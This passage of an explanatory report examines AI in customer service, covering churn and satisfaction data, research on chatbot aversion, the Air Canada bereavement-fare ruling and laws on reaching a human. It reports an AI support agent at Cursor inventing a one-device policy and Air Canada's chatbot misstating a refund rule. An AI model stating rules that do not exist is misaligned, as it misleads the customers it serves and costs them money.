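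Free phones apparently didn't drive Verizon's growth, because the company spent 41% less on promotional offers in the third quarter than a year earlier. But if rivals' offers become less generous, fewer people leave Verizon, whatever its service is like.

Churn is also too blunt a measure to show a moderate decline in customer service. Suppose a tenth of customers contact Verizon in a given month, and worse service raises the share of them who leave from 0.90% to 1.40%. That is a serious failure, but overall churn rises only from 0.90% to 0.95%, the level Verizon reported at the end of 2025. Some unhappy customers will also wait to leave until they have paid off a phone, so the effect may take months to appear.

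Customers may not choose a carrier for its customer service. In a J.D. Power survey, they most often named network quality (39%) and reputation (38%), followed by price (24%), according to ISE Magazine's *Wireless Network Quality Hits Record Levels, JD Power Study Finds* (2026). Customer service presumably affects reputation, but slowly.

### What outside surveys measured

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) interviews customers each year and scores companies from 0 to 100. In May 2026 satisfaction with wireless carriers reached a record 77, and satisfaction with the large network operators rose 1% to 76, according to ACSI (2026). T-Mobile led with 78. Its lead over Verizon grew from one point in 2025 to two in 2026, and AT&T tied with Verizon, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile beats Verizon and Samsung edges out Apple* (2026).

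This small loss of ground for Verizon may mean nothing. ACSI publishes whole numbers, so a true lead of 1.5 points could appear as one point in one year and two in the next. The interviews took place between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Particle News' *Samsung Edges Apple in US Phone Satisfaction, ACSI Finds* (2026). If they were evenly spread, only about a quarter came after most of the laid-off staff had left, and satisfaction would have needed to fall by four points in those months to lower Verizon's annual score by one.

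Verizon's 5G home internet service did better, with its satisfaction score rising 3% to 79, matching AT&T's fibre service. ACSI (2026) also found fewer complaints and better complaint handling among internet providers, but lists no such finding for mobile carriers.

J.D. Power's separate study of wireless customer care would have been the best public measure here, but by 2025 the company had merged it with a study of shops into a broader survey that also scores price and trust. The average score among large carriers' postpaid customers was 593 in J.D. Power (2025) and apparently 603 in the January 2026 edition, J.D. Power (2026). Most of the laid-off staff left in December, so the 2026 survey can reflect little of the effect.

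| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | How much of the later period followed the December departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's monthly consumer phone churn | 0.91% (July–September 2025) | 0.90% (January–March 2026) | all |
| Verizon's net gain in phone lines, third quarter | 44,000 (2025) | 406,000 (2026) | all |
| Verizon's ACSI score compared with T-Mobile's | 1 point behind (2025) | 2 points behind (2026) | about a quarter |
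| J.D. Power average for large carriers, postpaid | 593 (2025) | 603 (January 2026) | little or none |

The FCC takes complaints about carriers too, but the complaint records it publishes have traditionally left out the company's name. Even if it published counts for each carrier, they would need careful interpretation, as the surge in complaints to the CFPB showed. None of these sources clearly shows how service changed after the cuts.

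### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of the cuts, researchers would need monthly counts of Verizon's support workers, including its contractors' staff. They would also need waiting times and repeat-contact rates for the same kinds of question before and after the cuts, and a survey that reached customers who had given up on getting help.

AT&T and T-Mobile could then serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis, like the control workers at Taobao. This works only if nothing else important changed at one company and not the others. But besides introducing new prices, Verizon bought Frontier, a fibre internet company, in January 2026 and had a network outage that month, which Schulman acknowledged on the call described in MarketBeat's *Verizon Communications Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). AT&T will also become a poor comparison as it replaces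 its contractors.

Verizon could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning its billing questions to AI agents or support workers, then asking customers a week later whether their problem was solved. Prices and outages would affect both groups equally. Its spring experiment may have worked this way, but Schulman described only the result.

### Uber's cut before the automation

Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service division on 22 July 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI*, it was the first time the company had linked layoffs to AI. A spokesperson said Uber wanted to simplify its operations, get people working together in person and "continue to embrace AI".

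Megha Yethadka, who runs the Uber division, told staff that it had "made some strides" with AI but had become too complex and divided. "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes," she wrote. Uber did not say that AI was already doing the work of the people it dismissed.

When a rider disputes a cleaning fee, one team may hold the driver's photographs, another may decide on refunds and a third may handle the driver's pay, each with its own software and rules. An AI agent can use only the tools and instructions it has. If it can see only one team's records, it must pass the rider on, as a support worker would. If two teams' rules conflict, it may give different riders different answers.

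This is a reason to merge teams and rewrite procedures, but not necessarily to employ fewer people. Merging teams can make some managers and coordinators redundant, and Uber may have cut mainly those jobs. It hasn't said whether the people who left answered customers. If they did, Uber has cut staff before AI has saved the work, whereas auditors recommended that HMRC wait for the savings first.

Uber also told the division's remote workers to move to an office, in line with its company-wide policy. Some will probably leave instead, so the team may shrink by more than 10%. Uber could lose people who know how its fragmented procedures work in practice, and it needs that knowledge to write instructions for an AI agent.

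Uber's restructuring that summer had causes besides AI. In June it cut 23% of its human resources division after a new president took over. The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) left open whether the July cut would improve service or only reduce the payroll. Uber doesn't disclose how large its customer service operation is, and it published no waiting times, ratings or repeat-contact rates with the announcement. If it later reports that AI has improved service, outsiders will have no earlier figures to compare it with.

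## How customers react to being served by a machine

Customers gave low ratings to chats that Taobao's AI agent finished alone, perhaps because the service was worse or because they disliked being served by a machine. A firm can improve poor service with a better model, but that may do little about the dislike.

Customers' accounts of chatbots combine their reaction to the machine with their reaction to the quality of the service. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recall a recent contact with customer service. People who had used a chatbot rated the experience 2.2 out of five on average, while those who had dealt with a support worker gave 3.1. Most had reached the chatbot within a minute, but it had solved only 34–42% of their problems, while support workers had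 solved 79–87%. Customers would be less satisfied with the chatbot's success rate even if a person had served them.

### Identical service from a bot and a person

In six experiments described in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) had customers deal with either a bot or a person while holding the quality of service constant. One took place in a Dutch coffee shop, where a humanoid robot called Pepper took some of the orders, and others were online, with hotel booking agents and phone companies. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), the researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human. People who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings, whether or not they were right.

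*How to get people to like your chatbot*, a Science Says newsletter summary of the research for marketers, reports that satisfaction and willingness to recommend the firm fell by 8.8% in the coffee shop. Online, just telling people that a bot had served them lowered the score by 8.5%.

These effects are modest next to the gap in the recall survey, where chatbots scored 29% below support workers. If the figures were comparable, dislike of bots would explain about 30% of that gap, and worse service could explain most of the rest. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and people probably take different problems to chatbots and to workers.

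Customers rated the bots lower because they believed that firms automate to cut costs at the customer's expense. Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues (2023) give the same explanation in *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate*. Dukes and Zhu's model suggests that this belief is sometimes correct.

A 20% discount was enough to make up for being served by a bot. Customers who got the discount and dealt with a bot gave ratings within 0.4% of those from customers who paid full price and dealt with a person. This is weaker evidence that customers care about getting a fair share of the savings, because people tend to be happier with a cheaper purchase whoever serves them.

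A discount is also an expensive remedy. On a $60 monthly phone plan, a 20% discount costs the firm $12, nearly all of the $12.50 it saves when a $1 AI conversation replaces a $13.50 conversation with a worker. A firm could afford to do this once for a customer with a problem, but not every month for every customer.

Customers preferred the bot when it was clearly better. Those who got instant answers from a bot were up to 55% more satisfied than those who waited for a slower human. Science Says also reports that they were 75% more likely to stay with the brand and 166% more likely to sign up for its newsletter. These are relative increases, so the 166% could mean a rise from 3% to 8%. All the experiments measured immediate reactions and predate current AI agents.

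Later research on voice AI produced similar results. In three experiments reported in *The Feeling Skills Gap*, customers thought a firm cared less about them when a voice AI corrected a mistake than when a person did.

### Why people refuse a faster route

Many firms put a chatbot in front of their support workers, so the customer must choose between a quick attempt that may fail and a longer wait for someone who will probably succeed. Kagan and colleagues call this arrangement a gatekeeper, and they tested how people choose when they know the odds. If p is the chance that the chatbot solves the problem, then:

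average time with the chatbot first = time with chatbot + (1 − p) × (wait for a worker + time with worker)

In a typical choice, the support worker took 40 seconds, with 20 in the queue and 20 for the service. The chatbot took 20 seconds, but if it failed, the customer also had to spend the 40 seconds to be served by the worker. With a 75% chance of success, the chatbot route took an average of 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds, so a person who cared only about time would choose it.

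In the main experiment, 597 American participants each made 33 choices with different times and odds. Before they were paid, they had to sit through three of their choices, picked at random, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the chatbot route in about half of the choices. In the choices where that route was faster on average, the share of people who took it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if everyone had only wanted to save time.

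Kagan and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. In one version they left the two routes unnamed instead of calling them "chatbot" and "live agent". In another they also removed the risk, so that the two-stage route always had both stages but took the same average time as before. People chose that route only 4.5 times out of 11 with short waits and 4.3 times with long ones, while someone who cared only about saving time would have chosen it 5.5 times, so they apparently disliked being passed on. Uncertainty about how long the service would take put off more people. Labelling the first stage a chatbot made no detectable difference when each stage lasted about 20 seconds, but it reduced use further when the stages lasted about 40.

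The label also had no effect in two smaller tests where both options worked the same way. When 113 people chose between a chatbot and a human for the same 40-second task, 56 picked the human. Participants were choosing between two waits and had no reason to resent a firm for saving money at their expense, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Castelo and colleagues. The sample could also have missed a modest preference, because its margin of error is about nine points either way.

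With realistic waits, it can be sensible for customers to refuse a chatbot even when it is faster on average. Suppose the queue for a person takes ten minutes and the call takes five, while a chatbot takes three minutes and solves 40% of problems, as in the recall survey. Trying the chatbot first takes 3 + 0.6 × 15, or 12 minutes on average, compared with 15 for going straight to a person. But six in ten customers who try the chatbot end up spending 18 minutes, three more than if they had gone straight to a person.

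The chatbot needs to solve 20% of problems (3 / 15) to save customers time on average. That is close to the 17% at which an AI agent began to save the firm money in the earlier example, so a manager who looks at averages may see a gain for both the firm and its customers even when most customers find the chatbot a nuisance.

The cheapest remedies change the queue, not the chatbot. If the firm holds customers' places in the queue while they try the chatbot, the average in this example falls to about ten minutes, and nobody waits longer than if they had asked for a person at once. Kagan and colleagues modelled a much weaker version, in which customers the chatbot failed to help waited 10% less than others. They estimated that this would cut staffing costs by 11.5–14.7%, because more people would try the chatbot.

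When waits were long, showing people the average total time for each route raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points. When waits were short, having the chatbot admit when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always offering an answer, helped more. Combining these two measures with a third saved up to 19.7% of staffing costs in the model, which the researchers fitted to choices in the experiments, not to a real call centre.

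These participants waited seconds, had no real problem to solve and dealt with a "chatbot" that was only a series of prompts. The experiments may understate the aversion to chatbots, since use of the chatbot fell by another seven points when a real person answered in the human channel. But participants who had used chatbots in everyday life chose them more often, which may mean that aversion fades with experience, or only that people who like chatbots use them.

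Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a field experiment at a large telecoms company that replaced its recorded phone menu with a voice AI system. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often. This reaction also faded, perhaps because callers got used to the system or the company fixed early faults.

In the published version of their study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, Kagan and his co-authors show how a firm that ignores this aversion can invest in the wrong technology and hire the wrong number of workers. Such a firm will assume that customers take whichever route is faster on average, so more of them will queue for a person than it forecast. As the example of the 25-worker call centre showed, a small error like this can cause a long wait.

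### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Castelo and colleagues' online result implies that disclosing that an agent is a chatbot hurts a firm when the service is good. This harm seems to disappear when the service fails. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt studied disclosure in different service settings in *Trust me, I'm a bot*. According to RetailWire's *Should retailers continue the chatbot deception?*, customers reacted better to a chatbot that couldn't solve their problem if they knew it was a chatbot. Mozafari explained that disclosure helps people understand what went wrong, and that they forgive a chatbot's mistake more readily than a person's.

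Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, found that giving a chatbot humanlike features, such as a name and a face, could leave angry customers less satisfied, with a lower opinion of the firm and less inclined to buy from it again. These features raised expectations that the chatbot couldn't meet.

Newer experiments with AI-written text mostly find that disclosing the use of AI lowers trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on summaries of research, reviews several of them. In one, people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but the preference shrank when they did. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people consistently trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they used AI, because using it seemed less legitimate. Trust fell less among people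 who already liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy.

Those experiments don't cover customers with a wrong bill or a lost parcel. The drop in trust could be smaller in customer service, because someone who wants a refund may care less about who did the work than someone judging a writer does. It could also be larger, if customers read the disclosure as a sign that the firm is saving money on them.

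Not telling customers whether they are talking to a bot doesn't protect a firm, because they guess. Zhang and Narayandas found that some customers mistook support workers who replied quickly for bots. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls this a "spillover" from the chatbot that had just failed them. A firm might avoid this by clearly telling customers when a person has taken over.

### What people say and what they do

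In opinion polls, customers sound very hostile to being served by AI. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults that the software company Parloa published in June 2026. More than half said they had tried to get round a chatbot, and 44% of those had yelled "human" or "person". Only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request, and 30.4% did not trust it at all.

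Parloa sells AI agents for customer service, so it gains if firms conclude that their current bots are driving customers away and that customers would welcome better ones. The poll supports both ideas. About 85% of respondents said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

The respondents also disliked the human alternative. Asked for their biggest frustration, 25.9% named a bot that doesn't understand them, while 36.2% named either long hold times (22.8%) or being transferred several times (13.4%). Despite its headline, Tangermann's article gives figures for what people say they would do, not for how many have left a company.

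*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 results from 327 experimental studies with about 282,000 participants. The studies compared human staff with robots, chatbots and algorithms in jobs such as answering questions, recommending products and serving coffee. Customers tended to rate the machines lower on qualities such as trust, but they were about as likely to choose or buy from a machine as to choose or buy from a person.

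Making a machine seem human clearly helped only one of the three types, while qualities people associate with machines helped all three. This fits the evidence on angry customers and gives firms less reason to disguise an AI agent as a person.

However, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), which combined 468 results from 95 articles, found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average. Both analyses can be right if AI worsens customers' attitudes, which lowers the average, but hardly changes their purchases.

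Neither analysis is conclusive about customer service. Buying a coffee from a robot is quick and pleasant, whereas a person disputing a charge has already had a bad experience with the firm. Gelbrich and colleagues first submitted their paper in March 2023, so many of the studies presumably tested older systems.

Customers with few alternatives may also stay even when they are unhappy. Few studies follow customers long enough to measure how AI service affects loyalty. The exceptions described earlier, on AI-set refunds and AI debt collectors, suggest opposite effects.

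### When the AI solves the problem and a person is easy to reach

Supporters of automation reply that people object to bad bots but will accept an AI agent that solves their problem or passes them to a person when it can't. Much of the evidence supports them. People in Kagan and colleagues' experiments chose the chatbot more often as its success rate rose. In the example with realistic waits, a chatbot that solved 90% of problems would cut the average time from 15 minutes to 4.5 and leave only one customer in ten worse off. On Taobao, customers also gave normal ratings after technical escalations, in which a worker took over a request the AI agent couldn't handle.

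But solving customers' problems may not be enough to satisfy them. In *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go*, the consultancy Bain & Company argues that a machine's answer to a complex problem "often feels hollow" for reasons other than the bot's ability. Bain sells advice to companies, but its claim fits the results at Nubank, where AI agents came closest to expert workers on managing cards and fell furthest behind on debt.

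The AI agents at Salesforce and Taobao also solved well under nine in ten problems. Until that rate is much higher, whether customers accept an AI agent will depend heavily on how easily they can reach a human instead.

Easy access to a person costs money because some customers will skip the AI agent. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 contacts, each costing $1 for the AI agent to handle and $6 for a worker, and the AI agent solves 60% of those it receives. The firm spends $6,000 if workers handle every contact, $3,400 if every customer has to try the AI agent first, and $4,700 if half go straight to a person. Easy access therefore costs $1,300, half of the $2,600 saving. If a lost customer is worth $300 in future profit, as in the earlier refund example, forcing everyone to try the AI agent first costs more than it saves once it drives away five more customers per 1,000 contacts.

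## Air Canada's chatbot and the laws on reaching a human

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. When Moffatt asked about them, the airline's chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip.

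Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't give a refund. Moffatt then took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears claims of up to C$5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*).

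### Why the airline lost

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

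Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that the airline had made the statement carelessly. They also had to show that they had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

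The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore rejected this defence without deciding whether a tariff term could protect an airline. A firm that puts a clear disclaimer beside its AI agent might have a stronger defence, since customers would have less reason to rely on its answers, though consumer law often limits what firms can disclaim.

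Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He seems to have totalled the two fares as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, which cost Moffatt C$10.

Small claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), called the ruling an incremental step, because earlier law had dealt with tools that firms programmed in advance. Air Canada's chatbot may have been such a tool. The airline didn't explain how it worked, but the chat took place before ChatGPT came out, so the reply was probably prewritten text that an employee could have corrected in minutes. A language model writes a new reply each time, so a firm can't proofread its answers in the same way.

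### The policy that Cursor didn't have

In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them emailed customer support, an AI agent signing as "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Cursor had no such policy.

The email spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and explained that a change meant to improve security had probably caused the logouts. He said the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies to support emails.

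No court was involved, and the invented rule didn't entitle anyone to money. The company lost money because customers left. A standard subscription was $20 a month, so each cancellation cost it $240 a year in revenue, far more than answering a support email.

### How liability changes the savings

Suppose a wrong promise costs a firm $500 on average, roughly Moffatt's damages in US dollars. At the earlier prices of $1 for an AI contact and $13.50 for a contact with a worker, the firm saves $12.50 on each contact the AI agent handles. If it honours every wrong promise, the saving disappears once the AI agent's rate of wrong promises is 2.5 percentage points higher than that of support workers (12.50 / 500). For a firm that uses offshore workers at $6 a contact, the saving is $5 and the limit is 1 percentage point.

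Few misled customers will go as far as Moffatt, who spent 15 months pursuing about C$650. If only one in ten does, a firm that waits to be sued can make ten times as many mistakes for the same payout as if every misled customer sued. Liability is therefore a weaker incentive to avoid mistakes than it looks, because many customers give up, as they do when firms make refunds hard to get.

But an AI agent with a faulty instruction may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a support worker who misremembers a rule misleads only their own customers. If 2,000 passengers a year received Moffatt's answer and all of them claimed, the airline would owe $1 million. Lawyers can also bring a group claim more easily when many people were affected by the same mistake.

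A firm can lower this risk by forbidding its AI agent to make any commitments about money, but the agent would then solve fewer problems and more customers would need a human employee.

### Spain's three-minute rule

Moffatt's case settled who pays for a chatbot's mistake, but it gave customers no right to speak to a person. Spain's new customer service law, published in the official gazette as *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), does give them that right. It covers all suppliers of water, gas, electricity, post and most passenger transport. It also covers any other firm selling mainly to consumers if the firm or its group employs at least 250 people, has a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Foreign firms that sell in Spain must comply, and so must firms that use contractors or call centres abroad.

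Firms may use chatbots, but not as the only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a human at any point in an automated conversation. That person must give their name and answer in real time.

| When a customer... | The firm must... |
|---|---|
| phones, or asks for a person | respond within three minutes, on average, in 95% of cases |
| is unhappy with the support worker | transfer them to a supervisor, or call back the same working day if that takes three minutes or more |
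| reports a cut in a continuous basic service, such as electricity | reply within two hours |
| disputes a bill or charge | reply within five days |
| raises any other problem | resolve it within 15 working days |

Firms can't hang up on a caller because the wait has been long. A call doesn't count as answered if the phone system picks up at once but won't let the caller explain the problem and ask for a person. People aged 65 or over and people with disabilities go first in the phone queue.

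The three-minute rule is badly worded because it mixes an average with a share of calls. It could mean that 95% of callers must get an answer within three minutes, or that the average wait among the quickest 95% must be under three minutes. In the earlier example of a call centre with 200 six-minute calls an hour, the first, stricter reading requires 24 workers and the second requires 22.

### Exceptions, deadlines and fines

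Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first, which are weaker. Banks must offer a person and can't rely on automated answers alone, but they only have to answer calls as soon as their resources allow, and they have a month to deal with most complaints. Telecoms companies may use automated systems as long as they "ultimately" provide a person, and their customers have no right to a supervisor, even though the law's preamble names telecoms as a sector where bad service is especially serious. Klarna has a banking licence, so it would presumably follow the rules for banks.

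Firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. The law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, but its binding text gives them twelve.

The law sets no fines of its own, so a breach is punished under Spain's general consumer law, usually as a minor offence. Fines run from €150 to €10,000 for minor offences and up to €100,000 for serious ones, though authorities can exceed these limits to recover several times what the firm gained illegally. Even €10,000 is less than a year's full-time pay at Spain's minimum wage, so a large firm could find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to hire, unless inspectors fine it often or seek to recover what it saved.

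The law's measurement rules may matter more in the long run. Most firms must measure their service against its standards every year, have an accredited outside auditor check the figures and publish the audit on their website. The auditor must confirm that no measurement is off by more than 5%. Klarna, Salesforce and Verizon have published nothing comparable. Firms also can't ask customers for a satisfaction rating until the problem is resolved. Banks are also exempt from these rules.

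### The European Union

The EU's right to reach a human covers financial services that people buy online or by phone. It comes from a directive that has applied since 19 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023) summarises the rules. A seller must explain a loan, insurance policy or investment well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits them. If the seller does this through a chatbot or an automated adviser, the customer can ask for a human.

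This right is narrower than Spain's. *Distance marketing reforms*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the right is mainly meant to help people understand a contract before they sign it. After signing, customers have it only in justified cases, so someone whose card payment has gone missing may not be able to rely on it. The directive sets no maximum wait.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), its rule on explanations also doesn't apply where another EU law already has one, as with mortgages, investments and the sale of insurance. Several of these are among the products people are most likely to need explained. Each member state writes the directive into its own law. Ireland's regulations let customers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot, according to MHC's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

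The directive also addresses the hidden cancellation links described earlier, and this part applies beyond finance. Firms that sell online must provide an easily found function for withdrawing from a contract, so that withdrawing is no harder than signing up. The function covers only the cooling-off period after a purchase, so it doesn't help a customer who wants to end a subscription two years later.

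Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has also required AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. Customers who know they are talking to an AI can decide whether to ask for a person, but this rule doesn't ensure that one is available.

The Digital Fairness Act could go further by making digital contracts easier to cancel and banning online designs that deceive or manipulate customers. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve it, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*.

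According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover every trader with a website or app, and the Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. A chat window that hides how to reach a person might fall under the ban if regulators could show that it was likely to manipulate customers or distort their decisions about money.

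It is less clear whether the act will include an explicit right to reach a person. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the first legal commentary, concentrates on manipulative and addictive design and leaves AI agents for later. The Commission estimates that the proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of customers' lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That figure covers all the proposals, from influencers' advertising to video games, and customer service is presumably a small part of it.

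The new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Parliament and the governments often take more than a year to agree on a law of this size, so the act is unlikely to affect customers before 2029.

### The United States

No US federal law gives customers a general right to reach a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came closest to creating one for banks. Its 2023 review of chatbots warned banks that they could break the law if a chatbot gave wrong answers or failed to recognise a dispute, but the review created no new duties.

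Later that year the bureau issued a legal opinion that large banks must answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. One example it gave of an unlawful obstacle was forcing customers to deal with a chatbot that didn't understand them. In 2024 the bureau also said it would set limits on time-wasting chatbots, as part of a White House campaign against corporate red tape, but it did not do so before the change of government. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the opinion about large banks. The law the opinion interpreted is still in force, so a bank that blocks such requests may be breaking it. But the bureau is much less likely to act.

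The Federal Trade Commission had a similar setback with subscriptions. In 2024 it adopted a "click to cancel" rule that barred firms from making people who had signed up online talk to a worker or a chatbot to cancel. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the commission had skipped a required step in making it.

The Keep Call Centers in America bill would give callers a right to reach a person, though its main aim is to protect jobs. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it in the summer of 2025. Firms would have to tell callers where the support worker is and whether AI is in use, and transfer them on request to a person in the United States. A firm that moved a call centre abroad would have to warn the government 120 days ahead and could lose access to federal grants and loans. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it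 before the current session ends in early January 2027. The FCC's proposals of March 2026 have a similar aim.

States have gone further, but mostly on disclosure. In Utah, firms must tell customers they are talking to AI if they ask. A 2025 Maine law requires firms to disclose a chatbot that customers could mistake for a person. California's rule is closer to Spain's. Since January 2026, food delivery apps such as Uber Eats and DoorDash have had to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't deal with their problem.

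### The case for a right to a person

A right to reach a person matters most to customers whose problems an AI agent can't solve. The wheelchair user in the simulated complaints, for example, might have done better with a person who had the power to investigate the driver. The right would also help people who find it hard to explain themselves to a machine. According to the preamble to Spain's law, digital skills tend to be lower among older people, poorer people and people in small towns.

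A legal right to reach a human also limits what firms can gain from deliberate obstacles. A phone company that voluntarily gives customers an easy route to a worker pays for the extra calls, while rivals that don't save the money. If every company has to offer the same route, none is at a competitive disadvantage for doing so.

### The cost, and ways around the rule

Firms would need more workers. The table uses the earlier example of a call centre that gets 200 six-minute calls an hour, and assumes that 95% of callers must reach a worker within three minutes. The AI agent resolves 40% of the calls it takes, and the rest go to workers.

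| | Hours of work for workers, per hour | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 20 | 24 |
| Every caller must try the AI agent first | 12 | 16 |
| Half the callers ask for a person at once | 16 | 20 |

If callers can skip the AI agent, the firm needs four more workers, which halves the number it saves. It would pass some of this cost on through higher prices, including to customers who never call. Fewer callers should want to skip the AI agent as it improves, as in Kagan and colleagues' experiments, so the right to skip it costs the firm most where the agent is least useful.

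If a rule sets no maximum wait, a firm can comply and still make it hard to reach a person. It could offer a person on the first screen but leave customers in a queue for an hour, and many would go back to the AI agent or give up. The EU's directive and California's rule both have this weakness. Spain's rule doesn't, but its speed target could lead workers to rush calls, as handling-time targets did.

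The person who answers may also have no power to help. Spain's law doesn't set a minimum amount that support workers must be able to refund, so a firm could put customers through in two minutes to someone who can only repeat what the AI agent told them. The law does make this harder, because customers can ask for a supervisor, and a firm that rejects a claim must answer each point with reasons and can't send a generic reply. If there is a dispute about whether the firm followed the law, the firm must prove that it did.

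### Evidence so far

There is no evidence yet of how these rights affect customers, costs or jobs. Spanish firms have until the end of December 2026 to comply, and the EU's right for financial services is less than six months old. The closest hint comes from Salesforce, whose managers reported that satisfaction improved, by their own assessment, after they made it easier to reach a person.

Spain should produce the first useful figures. Firms covered by its law will have to measure their answering times for 2027 and have the documentation ready for inspectors by the end of March 2028. Researchers could then compare firms just above the law's size threshold with similar firms just below it, if the smaller ones keep records too. Researchers would still need to ask customers whether their problems were solved, because the law requires firms to measure answering speed and customer satisfaction,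 but not how many customers come back with the same problem.
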